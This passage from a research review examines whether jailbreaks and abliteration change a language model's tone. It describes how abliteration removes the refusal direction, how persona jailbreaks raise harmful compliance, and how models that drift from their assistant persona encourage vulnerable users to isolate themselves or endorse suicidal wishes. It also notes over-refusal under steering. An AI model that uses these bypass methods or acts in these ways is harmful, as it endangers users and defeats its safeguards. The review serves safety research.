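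Recent work casts further doubt on personality questionnaires, which ask the model to describe itself. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models standard human questionnaires and then tasks that measured behaviour such as risk-taking and flattery. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50% expected by chance. A prompt that told models to be agreeable raised their agreeableness scores sharply but had almost no effect on how readily they gave in to the user's opinion. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also concludes that questionnaire profiles do not reliably describe how models behave in realistic conversations.

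Models' self-reports matched their behaviour poorly even on a questionnaire written for chatbots rather than humans. Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding needless disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models. The models answered consistently, but the average correlation between their answers and human ratings of their behaviour was only 0.09. Wordiness was a partial exception.

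Contreras also found that models' self-descriptions of responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user, correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's. This was a single comparison across 25 models, so it is only suggestive. Still, questionnaire scores and a model judge's ratings could agree and both be wrong about how a reply strikes people.

These findings also weaken the questionnaire results of Kabir and Tiganj, because a model's scores could really shift without changing how it treats anyone.

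Researchers can also examine a model's internals, for instance by measuring its position on the Assistant Axis. These measurements may help explain a change in tone, but they cannot establish that one occurred. Earlier work had linked sudden turns in how the weights changed during training to the start of misalignment, but Rao and colleagues found that these turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour. Abliteration also alters the activity that researchers want to measure, so a direction found in the original model may not mean the same thing in the edited one.

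### Hostile replies and confused ones

A bypass may damage a model enough that some of its replies make no sense. If a judge scores replies only on whether they are good for the user, nonsense will probably get a low score, and the damage may then look like malice. That would make it harder to test the damage account against the released-hostility account.

The usual solution is to score coherence separately. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, counted a reply as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish would not count. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore human values when scoring coherence, and its rubric allows a perfect score for "something a mean person might say".

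Coherence can fall sharply without a large rise in misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found that the share of coherent replies from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points after training, the largest drop of any model they tested, but the model's misalignment rose only moderately. Ministral-3-14B had the largest increase in misalignment and also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability. They caution that part of its misalignment score may reflect this loss of ability.

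Dropping incoherent replies can skew the results, because the coherent ones may come from easier prompts. Suppose a version writes 300 incoherent replies and 700 coherent ones, 7 of which are hostile. Hostile replies make up 0.7% of all replies but 1% of coherent ones. A report should give both rates and the number of incoherent replies, so that readers can see whether a higher rate comes from more hostility or a smaller denominator.

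### How many replies does a test need?

Because hostile replies are rare, a test needs many samples. By the 3/*n* rule for clean runs, 3,000 independent replies without a hostile one put the true rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from finding the rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

A smaller test rules out much less. Some conditions in Bose had 160 replies. Where none were hostile, the upper limit on the true rate was 2.3%, using a slightly more cautious formula, so a rate of one hostile reply in 50 could have gone undetected.

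Comparing two versions is harder than putting a limit on one. Suppose that the original is hostile 0.5% of the time and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 1.5%. A common standard is 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The standard formula for the number of replies from each version is:

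*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.005 and *p*₂ = 0.015, the formula gives about 1,550 independent replies per version. The original would then produce about 8 hostile replies and the bypassed version about 23.

Ten replies to one prompt are not independent, however. If a question about a failed exam draws one cutting reply, it is likelier than other questions to draw a second. The within-prompt correlation measures how much more alike replies to the same prompt are than replies to different prompts. With *m* replies per prompt and a correlation of *r*, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For ten replies and a correlation of 0.3:

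1,550 × (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 1,550 × 3.7 ≈ 5,700 replies per version

That means about 570 prompts with ten replies each, instead of 1,550 with one reply. If new prompts are easy to write, adding them is more efficient than repeating old ones. Giving both versions the same prompts may also somewhat reduce the number of prompts needed, because a prompt that invites a sharp answer affects both.

The same correction weakens the earlier result. If the 3,000 clean replies came from 300 prompts with the same correlation, they would count as only about 810 independent replies, and the upper limit would rise from 0.1% to almost 0.4%. Bose similarly warns that the 41,904 recorded responses in one dataset are repeated calls to a few models, not 41,904 separate observations.

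### Why most flags can be wrong

These calculations assume that the scorer never makes a mistake. Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of hostile replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. Take a judge that catches 90% of hostile replies and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, and suppose that the true rate of hostility is 0.1%. Among 100,000 replies, the expected numbers are:

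| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not hostile | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the judge's 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%. The measured rate of hostility would be 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, because the judge's low error rate applies to a very large number of harmless replies.

A model judge's flags are more likely to be right when misaligned replies are common. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), raters who did not know the experimental condition checked 320 replies. The model judge had caught 85.1% of the misaligned ones and correctly passed 98.9% of the others, and 93% of its flags were right. Those figures imply that about 15% of the replies were misaligned. If the true rate were 0.1%, only about 7% of the flags from a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would be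 right.

If the judge's error rates are known, a researcher can correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating them from replies that people have also labelled, and then calculating:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), which gives the true rate of 0.1%. Lee and colleagues also provide a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty in the human-labelled sample.

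That margin is a serious obstacle for very rare replies. If the judge flags 1.1% of harmless replies instead of the assumed 1%, the corrected rate is about 0.2%, double the true rate. To measure a false-flag rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless replies. It's much easier to have people read every flagged reply. A set of 3,000 replies would produce about 33 flags, of which roughly 3 would be hostile.

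People should also read a random sample of the replies that the judge did not flag, because the judge can miss misaligned ones. In a second check for *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, a rater looked at 80 outputs and confirmed all 14 of the judge's flags, but also found 20 misaligned replies that the judge had missed. The researchers deliberately included some borderline cases among the 80, so this result doesn't give a general miss rate.

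A judge that makes different mistakes on the two versions of a model can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that abliteration makes a model's replies blunter but no more hostile, and that the judge wrongly flags 1% of the original replies and 2% of the blunter ones. If it also correctly flags 0.1% of the replies from each version, the flagged rate would rise from 1.1% to 2.1%, and the bypass would seem to have nearly doubled the hostility.

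Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it evaluates. When judging whether answers to biology exam questions were correct, one judge was little better than guessing for Gemma 3 12B but clearly better for Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler shows that a correction which assumes equal error rates can even identify the wrong model as better with high confidence. In a tone study, people should therefore label a sample from each version, including the control, and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each.

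### Predictions made in advance

A researcher with several thousand replies can analyse them in many ways, such as by subject, judge, cut-off or type of rudeness. Some of these analyses will show a difference by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Preregistration guards against fitting the prediction to the result. Before collecting data, the researcher publishes a dated plan that states the prediction, the prompts, the number of replies, the judge, the cut-off and the rules for leaving replies out. The prediction might be that hostile replies to neutral prompts will be at least one percentage point more common after abliteration than after a random edit.

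Suppose the overall prediction fails, but the abliterated model is ruder about cooking when the cut-off is 40. That pattern may be real, but the researcher found it by looking through many possible patterns, so the same data cannot be used to test it independently. The researcher can instead treat it as a prediction and test it in a new experiment with fresh replies.

Researchers who preregister a study can still change their plan if they disclose the changes. Contreras listed every departure from the plan, treated later analyses as exploratory, and reported that the model judges' agreement fell below the planned standard for three of the five traits. Bose planned to summarize each psychological effect in a single score, but dropped the score after seeing that it hid important differences. Bose still released the original plan, including the abandoned rule.

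It helps to choose the judge early, since different judges can give different answers. *Correct, Don't Delete* specified in advance that GPT-5.6 Luna would be the main judge if its scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.9 or higher and the main comparisons kept the same direction. GPT-5.6 Luna met both conditions. The paper also reports the main comparisons under all three judges, so readers can see which results depended on the choice.

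The refusal-only account predicts that the tone will stay the same. Failing to find a difference isn't enough to confirm this, since a small test would fail to find one anyway. The researcher has to set in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then show that the measured difference, including its margin of error, falls within that limit. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, the limit for one comparison was about 4.5 percentage points. That would be too wide for hostility, where a rise from 0.1% to 4% could pass as no change.

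The damage account most needs a test planned in advance, because it allows the tone to shift in any direction and so can seem to explain almost any result afterwards. A preregistered comparison with random edits could provide evidence against it. If removing the refusal direction changed the tone much more than equally large random edits did, and in the same direction in every model, general damage would be a poor explanation.

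## Do prompts that get past safeguards change the model's character?

Many jailbreaks give the model a character to play, often one who has no rules or enjoys breaking them. Some also ask for swearing or contempt. Others forbid apologies and warnings, which makes the replies colder even if nothing else in the model has changed. A rude tone may therefore come from the request rather than from the loss of the safeguard. Copilot's threats as "SupremacyAGI" are an extreme case, since the prompt itself described SupremacyAGI as a tyrant.

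The same problem affects measurements taken inside a model. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on models trained to be "evil". Successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated an internal direction for the evil character, while failed direct requests for harmful content left it near its usual level. But the two groups of prompts differed both in whether they used a persona and in whether they bypassed the safeguards, so the activation could have come from either playing the character or complying. Testing direct requests that succeeded, or persona prompts that failed, would have helped to separate these explanations.

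### How the Assistant Axis works

The Assistant Axis describes a way to measure how far a prompt moves a model from its usual character. Lu and colleagues computed this measure for Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, and each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. They included a question about people who take credit for others' work because a diplomatic character would answer it differently from an acerbic one.

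A judge model removed the replies in which the model had not taken on the role. For each role, the team then averaged the model's internal activity over the remaining replies to get a vector (a list of numbers). They computed the axis by subtracting the average of these role vectors from the average activity in 1,200 replies that the model wrote as itself. A model's position on the axis is its projection, or how far its activity extends in that direction. A higher value means the model is closer to the default assistant.

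Subtracting one average from another always produces some direction, so the team checked whether this one reflected a major difference between roles. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the role vectors alone. The roles' positions along the main direction were nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. This direction also resembled the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The default assistant was almost at one extreme of this direction but nearer the middle of the others. In these models, the largest difference between characters is therefore roughly how much they resemble the assistant.

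The result does not seem to depend on the exact list of roles. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that a vector built from only five roles at the far end had a cosine similarity of 0.831 with the published axis. The similarity between such a vector and an axis computed in the same language was lower for languages with little training text (0.596) than for languages with plenty (0.771).

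In Qwen, the traits near the assistant end of the axis included "transparent" and "grounded", while "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" were at the other end. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main direction ran from traits such as calm and methodical to ones such as flippant and bitter. A model that moves away from the assistant may therefore become more like bards and romantics as well as some unpleasant characters.

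The axis does not measure refusal either. Zhong and Li found that it was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, with cosine similarities of −0.118 in a Llama model and −0.060 in a Qwen model. This does not prove that the two are independent, because the "compliant" persona was also nearly at right angles to the refusal direction and still switched refusals off.

### What moves a model away from the assistant

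To test persona jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues took 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question from an existing collection that covers 44 kinds of harm. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without the persona prompt, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with it. A model judge scored the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

The team then pushed the models' activity toward the assistant end as the models answered. Harmful answers became much rarer, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, a model engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama played an extremist who wanted to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. Pushing the activity the other way made harmful answers slightly more common. Because the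 researchers changed the activity's position directly, these results are evidence that the position helps cause harmful answers.

However, in the test that included the angel and the demon, position on the axis accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. The test followed each of 2,750 role-playing openings with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, and squaring it gives the share of variation.

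A jailbreak can wear off during a conversation. In one example, the first message told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading. Qwen's position dropped as it began to answer unethical requests. Questions about the broker's background lowered it again, while requests for practical explanations raised it, such as how a hobby trader might do research. After several explanations, Qwen was back in its normal range. In half of the repeated runs, it then refused to answer a question about getting a fake passport, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

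Models can also drift from their assistant persona when nobody has tried a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues tested three models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with three other models playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The pattern was the same whichever model played the user.

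The position of the model's next reply on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position. The message's content accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its last reply. Messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, or that disclosed emotional distress, tended to move it away. Technical questions and requests for a checklist or an edit kept it close.

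Roose's questions to Bing about life without rules resemble the messages that caused drift. By the same pattern, his practical question about a rake should have returned the chatbot to its usual character, but it did not. Bing ran on a different model, and one conversation is too little evidence to confirm or refute the pattern.

### How drifted models talk

Because Lu and colleagues did not score hostility toward the user, the evidence about tone comes from the examples they published.

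When the researchers artificially pushed Qwen away from the assistant persona, it gave some odd but not malicious answers. In the role of an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushed further, in the role of a debugger, it wrote that it prayed to "the god of the code".

The models that drifted during conversations were mostly affectionate. One simulated user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen hedged at first, then called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", even after the user mentioned their family was worried. Another user confided in Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen answered, "I will be with you forever". Llama was cautious at first with a user who was growing attached to it, but later claimed a special bond and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

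These replies are warm in tone but dangerous as advice, because they encouraged vulnerable people to isolate themselves. They resemble Bing's attachment to Roose much more than Gemini's message to Reddy.

In these examples, the model shows devotion as the assistant character weakens, whereas the released-hostility account would lead us to expect contempt. The role account explains them better, because each user was looking for a confidant and the model became one. But the researchers chose these conversations to illustrate harmful drift, so we can't tell from them how often a drifted model is affectionate, hostile or merely odd.

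### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues also tested activation capping, which stops a model's position from falling below a set level. At each step, the method changes the internal activity *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, *h* · *v* is the model's position on it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 5 and the model is at 3, the bracket equals −2, so the formula moves the activity 2 units toward the assistant. If the model is at 7, the bracket equals zero and nothing changes.

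The team set *τ* at the level that a quarter of 912,000 earlier replies fell below. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers had compared many settings on these same tests and reported the best, so the result may be somewhat inflated. Even with this reduction, a model that gave harmful answers 80% of the time would still do so about 32% of the time.

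When the team replayed the example conversations with capping, Qwen encouraged the isolated user to seek real-world connections and no longer reinforced the other user's delusions. Llama treated the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress.

In the insider-trading conversation, capped Qwen still accepted the role of the broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A model can therefore play a shady character without losing its safeguards, which means researchers can study the role and the safeguards separately.

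### Does an assigned character last?

A persona can also weaken refusals when the prompt isn't written to bypass them. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the manager from *The Office*. They used a small and a large model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron families, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model without a persona served as the baseline.

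Each model held conversations of more than 100 rounds, in which the user either interviewed the character about its life and opinions or asked for ordinary things such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and added a test question at each. The safety questions came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmful requests with similar-sounding harmless ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

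At the start, the models with personas refused fewer harmful requests than the baseline but more harmless ones. Gemini, playing the sharp-tongued teenager Juno MacGuff, refused to give Minnie Mouse's address, saying it was "not some Disney character's personal assistant". That reply is ruder and less compliant than the baseline's, so a model can become ruder without becoming more compliant.

The drop in refusals probably overstates how much harmful help the models gave. The scoring counted only explicit refusals, so jokes and digressions counted as answers. For example, when someone asked how to "snipe" a politician, Gemma, playing Michael Scott, talked about exposing the politician's lack of connection with the people, which counted as an answer even though it didn't help anyone commit violence.

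As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful requests, approaching the baseline. Their characters faded over the same period, and did so faster when the user asked for practical help than when the user interviewed them. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the personas from the baseline had fallen by about 41%. Since refusals returned as the characters faded, the personas themselves had probably reduced them. In the interview conversations, however, the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests, which moved them further from the baseline.

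These characters had many traits besides rudeness, and the study did not score hostility. Reani and colleagues tested an abrasive tone directly in their 100 scripted conversations. The sarcastic persona mocked and irritated the user but was still supposed to give sound advice, and the cold persona avoided all warmth. The 10,000 user messages covered entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 90,000 replies to them in the default, sarcastic and cold conditions.

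The instructions worked at first. In the first 33 turns, the sarcastic persona raised the negative emotion score by 3 to 4 points on the 7-point scale in all three models. The table shows how far each persona was from the same model's default style early and late in the conversation. For sarcasm, the distance combines scores for harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication. For coldness, it combines scores for empathic language and how human the model seemed.

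| Model | Sarcastic persona, early → late | Cold persona, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

The abrasive style weakened by more than half in DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini but hardly at all in Gemini. The cold style became warmer in all three. Sarcasm faded faster in conversations about money or health than in those about entertainment.

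The team's scoring method has a weakness. For each reply, the team gave the model judge three human-rated examples from the same persona and the same stage of the conversation, all taken from an earlier run with DeepSeek. If the late examples were mild, they may have led the judge to score other late replies as mild too. Gemini's scores stayed high under the same procedure, so the examples cannot explain all of the fading, but a judge without them would give a more reliable estimate of it.

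Reani and colleagues told a fourth persona to behave in unethical and psychologically harmful ways, and tested it separately to keep its replies out of the main data. They sent each model the same message about mental health 100 times. GPT-4o-mini refused or gave a safe answer every time, and Gemini complied every time. The DeepSeek service returned a block or an error every time, so it is unclear what the model would have written. Because the test used only one message, it is also weak evidence of how the models would respond to others.

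Persona effects therefore often weaken with ordinary use. Qwen's return to normal after several practical questions fits this pattern, and would be hard to explain if the instructions had released a lasting hostile disposition. But the sarcastic persona was not a jailbreak, so its fading shows only that models can lose an assigned manner, and some, such as Gemini, keep it for at least 100 turns.

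### Separating the role from the bypass

To find out whether the character or the lost safeguard changes the tone, a researcher needs four versions of the same test:

| | Refusals intact | Refusals bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| **No persona** | The ordinary assistant | A jailbreak that assigns no character |
| **Persona** | A character who still refuses harmful requests | The same character with a jailbreak |

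Every version gets the same neutral questions, and scorers who can't see the prompts rate the replies for hostility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ordinary assistant is hostile in 0.5% of replies and a rude character who still refuses is hostile in 20%. If the jailbreak without a character stays at 0.5% and the combination stays at 20%, the role explains the whole change. If the jailbreak without a character rises to 5%, a role can't explain that increase.

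The two causes may also strengthen each other. The interaction measures any effect of the combination beyond the separate effects of its parts:

interaction = both − persona only − bypass only + neither

If the combination produced hostility in 30% of replies and the bypass alone had no effect, the interaction would be 30 − 20 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 10 percentage points. The bypass may have removed safeguards that limited how fully the model played the rude character. That would be a real effect of the bypass, but not evidence that the model had any hostility of its own.

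A kind character makes the test sharper, because the released-hostility account predicts some contempt even from a gentle grandfather.

The four conditions are hard to separate in practice. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that a persona can weaken refusals by itself, so a researcher has to measure refusals in every condition rather than assume they are intact. Activation capping could help separate the conditions, since Qwen with capped activations played the broker while declining the unethical requests.

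An interaction takes more data to detect than a simple difference. Suppose that hostility occurs in 0.5% of replies in three of the conditions and 1.5% in the combination. With the same 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm as in the two-version test, the number of independent replies per condition is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [3 × 0.005 × 0.995 + 0.015 × 0.985] / 0.01² ≈ 2,330

That is about 9,300 replies in total, three times as many as the two-version test needs. Reani and colleagues scored 90,000, so the number of replies is not the main obstacle.

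Nobody appears to have published this comparison with tone as the outcome. The nearest equivalent is by Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, who varied the persona separately from the other parts of role-play prompts and found that the effect of each part depended on which others were present. They measured refusal and harmful compliance. Other studies cover parts of the design:

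| Condition | Closest evidence | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Persona only | Reani and colleagues, sarcastic and cold personas | Tone, over 100 turns |
| Persona only, with weaker refusals | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Refusals and how well the character lasted |
| Bypass only | Kabir and Tiganj, by changing the weights | Personality questionnaires |
| Both | Lu and colleagues, persona jailbreaks | Harmful answers and position on the axis |

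These results can't be combined directly because the studies used different models, prompts and scores. There is the least evidence on jailbreaks without a character, which matter most for the released-hostility account. Chowdhury and colleagues may already have useful data on these. They paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and tried all the combinations of prompt parts on both, including those with no persona. If they kept the replies to the harmless requests, someone could score them for tone without running the models again.

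## Does removing refusals from a model's weights change how it speaks?

Abliteration adds nothing to the conversation, so it comes closer than any prompt to bypassing refusals without introducing a character. Any change in tone must come from the edited model or the files that accompany it.

### What abliteration does

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a single refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models. Suppressing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction strengthened, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

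Abliteration permanently suppresses refusals by editing the model's weights. It needs no retraining and no examples of harmful answers, which helps explain why it is popular with people who publish "uncensored" models. Its reputation for precision comes from Arditi and colleagues, who wrote that the edit "surgically disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities". By capabilities they meant scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and a model could lose its courtesy without scoring lower on those tests.

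Removing refusals inevitably changes some of a model's wording. Arditi and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and a model that rarely refuses will use these phrases less. Counting apologies across all requests would therefore make an abliterated model seem colder, even if its answers to ordinary questions were unchanged.

An abliterated model can still respond to its system prompt. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6% when it had its default one, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B complied about as often either way. An operator's instructions may therefore still affect how an edited model speaks.

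### Are refusal and persona separate inside the model?

Zhong and Li measured the angle between the refusal direction and a "compliant" persona direction in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The cosine was −0.18 in Llama (about 100 degrees) and −0.28 in Qwen (about 106 degrees). The overlap, measured by the squared cosine, is small, at about 3% in Llama and 8% in Qwen. It is probably not due to chance, because cosines with a random direction stayed below 0.045 in absolute value.

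Because the refusal direction overlaps little with the direction for this persona, removing it should leave most of the persona in place. But later layers of a model combine signals that start out separate, and the compliant persona switched off refusals in Llama despite the small overlap. Zhong and Li looked for the layers where this happened. Strengthening the refusal direction at a layer before they added the persona signal left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%, while strengthening it after that point raised the rate to as much as 65.5%. Removing the persona signal two layers after they added it brought the rate back to 85.9%, while removing a random signal at the same layer had no effect.

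The researchers conclude that the model still identifies requests it should refuse, but the persona determines whether it refuses them in its reply. The evidence for this is weaker than their headline result suggests. Llama's refusal rate returned to 96.8% when they removed the persona signal, but they removed it at the same layer where they had just added it, which largely cancels the addition. The 85.9% figure is a fairer test.

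The result is also less surprising because they built the persona by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to withhold, deflect and refuse. A direction built from that contrast would probably affect refusals, while one for cheerfulness or bad temper might not.

In a separate experiment, Zhong and Li found directions in small models for eight traits in four opposing pairs: evil and nurturing, callous and supportive, hostile and patient, arrogant and diplomatic. They pushed the models along each direction, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 100 for hostility, emotional attunement and coherence. The unpleasant traits raised hostility, and the pleasant ones raised attunement. The two directions in each pair had roughly equal and opposite effects, although Zhong and Li had computed them separately.

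The experiment didn't include hostility and attunement scores after removing the refusal direction, though those scores would matter most for abliteration. Zhong and Li showed that persona can control refusal, but abliteration would change the persona only if refusal also influenced persona.

Zhong and Li labeled 56.2% of Llama's replies to harmful requests under the compliant persona "degenerate", a figure that probably mixes real confusion with evasive answers. They describe these replies as typically incoherent or off-topic, but the label covers every reply that neither contained a listed refusal phrase nor counted as harmful. It would therefore include vague but sensible answers and unusually worded refusals. Even unmodified Qwen had 25.9% of its replies in this category. The researchers also cut replies off at 150 tokens (word pieces), so some may have ended before they reached anything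 harmful. On 50 harmless questions, such as how a refrigerator works, every reply from both models was coherent under the same persona, so the push toward that persona did not break the models in general.

### How the refusal signal affects wording

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied the language of refusals in Gemma 2 9B. This model tends to turn down a request for a weapon with warnings about harm, and a request for its system prompt with remarks about being a language model. They found a separate direction for each kind of refusal, about 75 degrees apart. They then switched off 250 internal features linked to one kind or the other at a middle layer, which is a narrower change than abliteration. A model judge sorted the replies to 20 prompts of each kind:

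| Prompts | Formal refusals | Deflections | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model itself | 13 → 8 | 7 → 10 | 0 → 2 |
| Harmful requests | 20 → 14 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 5 |

After researchers removed refusals from its weights, the model often responded to questions about itself with a softer change of subject instead of a formal "I cannot". This shift toward deflection is only suggestive, because a difference of five replies out of 20 could be chance. On harmful requests, most of the lost refusals were replaced by replies that neither refused nor deflected. When the researchers made the same kind of change near the end of the model, some refusals of harmful requests turned into impersonal warnings such as "This is a dangerous request".

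For questions about the model itself, the share of replies containing a listed refusal phrase fell from 100% to 35%, but the judge still classed 90% of the replies as refusals or deflections. The phrase count missed many of these because the model declined in words that were not on the list.

Khindkar and Povarova found a larger effect when they did the opposite and strengthened the harmful-content direction while the model answered ten questions about itself. The model still refused most of them, but words and phrases from a safety list, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of equal strength produced rates between 1.13 and 2.16. The list included set phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that different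 refusal directions led models to give different reasons for refusing.

The refusal direction therefore seems to affect some of the wary, official vocabulary that people associate with chatbots, as well as the decision to refuse. Removing it could make a model sound more relaxed or more blunt. Neither study scored the tone of answers unrelated to refusal, so it is unclear whether the change extends to them.

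### Abliterated models as stock analysts

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave models a task with nothing to refuse. Each model played the research director of a simulated fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. It read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate, predicted whether a stock would go up or down, stated its confidence, and wrote a one-sentence "confession" against its own decision.

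The study compared Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B with abliterated versions from huihui-ai, which publishes the largest public catalogue of such models. Each of the four models made five predictions per week for 60 stocks over 18 weeks:

4 × 5 × 60 × 18 = 21,600 predictions

Fafuła chose stocks because their direction over one week is close to random. If one model consistently predicts more rises than another from the same evidence, the difference reflects inclination rather than skill. No version beat buying and holding the market, and none refused a request.

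| Measure | Change in Gemma | Change in Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "up" predictions | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Preregistered and confirmed |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of confession | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 | Exploratory |
| Concessions, such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 | Exploratory |
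| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |

The abliterated models' greater optimism is unlikely to be due to chance or to the period studied. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference were 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen, even though Fafuła treated the data as only 18 independent weeks. The market rose overall, but both versions of each model read the same news, and the abliterated versions were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell.

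The models used fewer words of doubt on neutral material, which is a change of tone. But they also made more concessions, so they did not simply become less cautious. When Fafuła counted doubts and concessions together, the total rose in Gemma and fell in Qwen. The models' decisions became neither more nor less consistent. All four versions gave the same answer in all five attempts at least 91% of the time.

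Only one of Fafuła's three preregistered predictions succeeded, which was that the models would express more optimism after abliteration. He had also predicted that the original models would more often state a confidence of 0.45 or lower, but almost no reply from any version did. When he raised the cut-off to 0.60 after seeing the data, Gemma's low-confidence replies rose from 16% to 30% after abliteration, contrary to the prediction. The results agree with his third prediction, that the original models would use more words of doubt, but he reports this as exploratory because he fixed the list of words after the run instead of before it, as he had promised.

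### How faulty files produced false findings

When Fafuła compared uncompressed files, the abliterated Gemma was slightly less confident than the original. In an earlier pilot, the abliterated model had seemed much more confident, and its low-confidence answers had disappeared. But different programs had also compressed the two models' weights in that pilot, and one model had a patched chat template.

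The pilot models had also seemed inconsistent. In 45% of cases, five attempts at the same prediction did not all agree, compared with 5% to 9% in the clean study. Fafuła attributes much of this to the pilot's more complicated prompt and to noise from compression.

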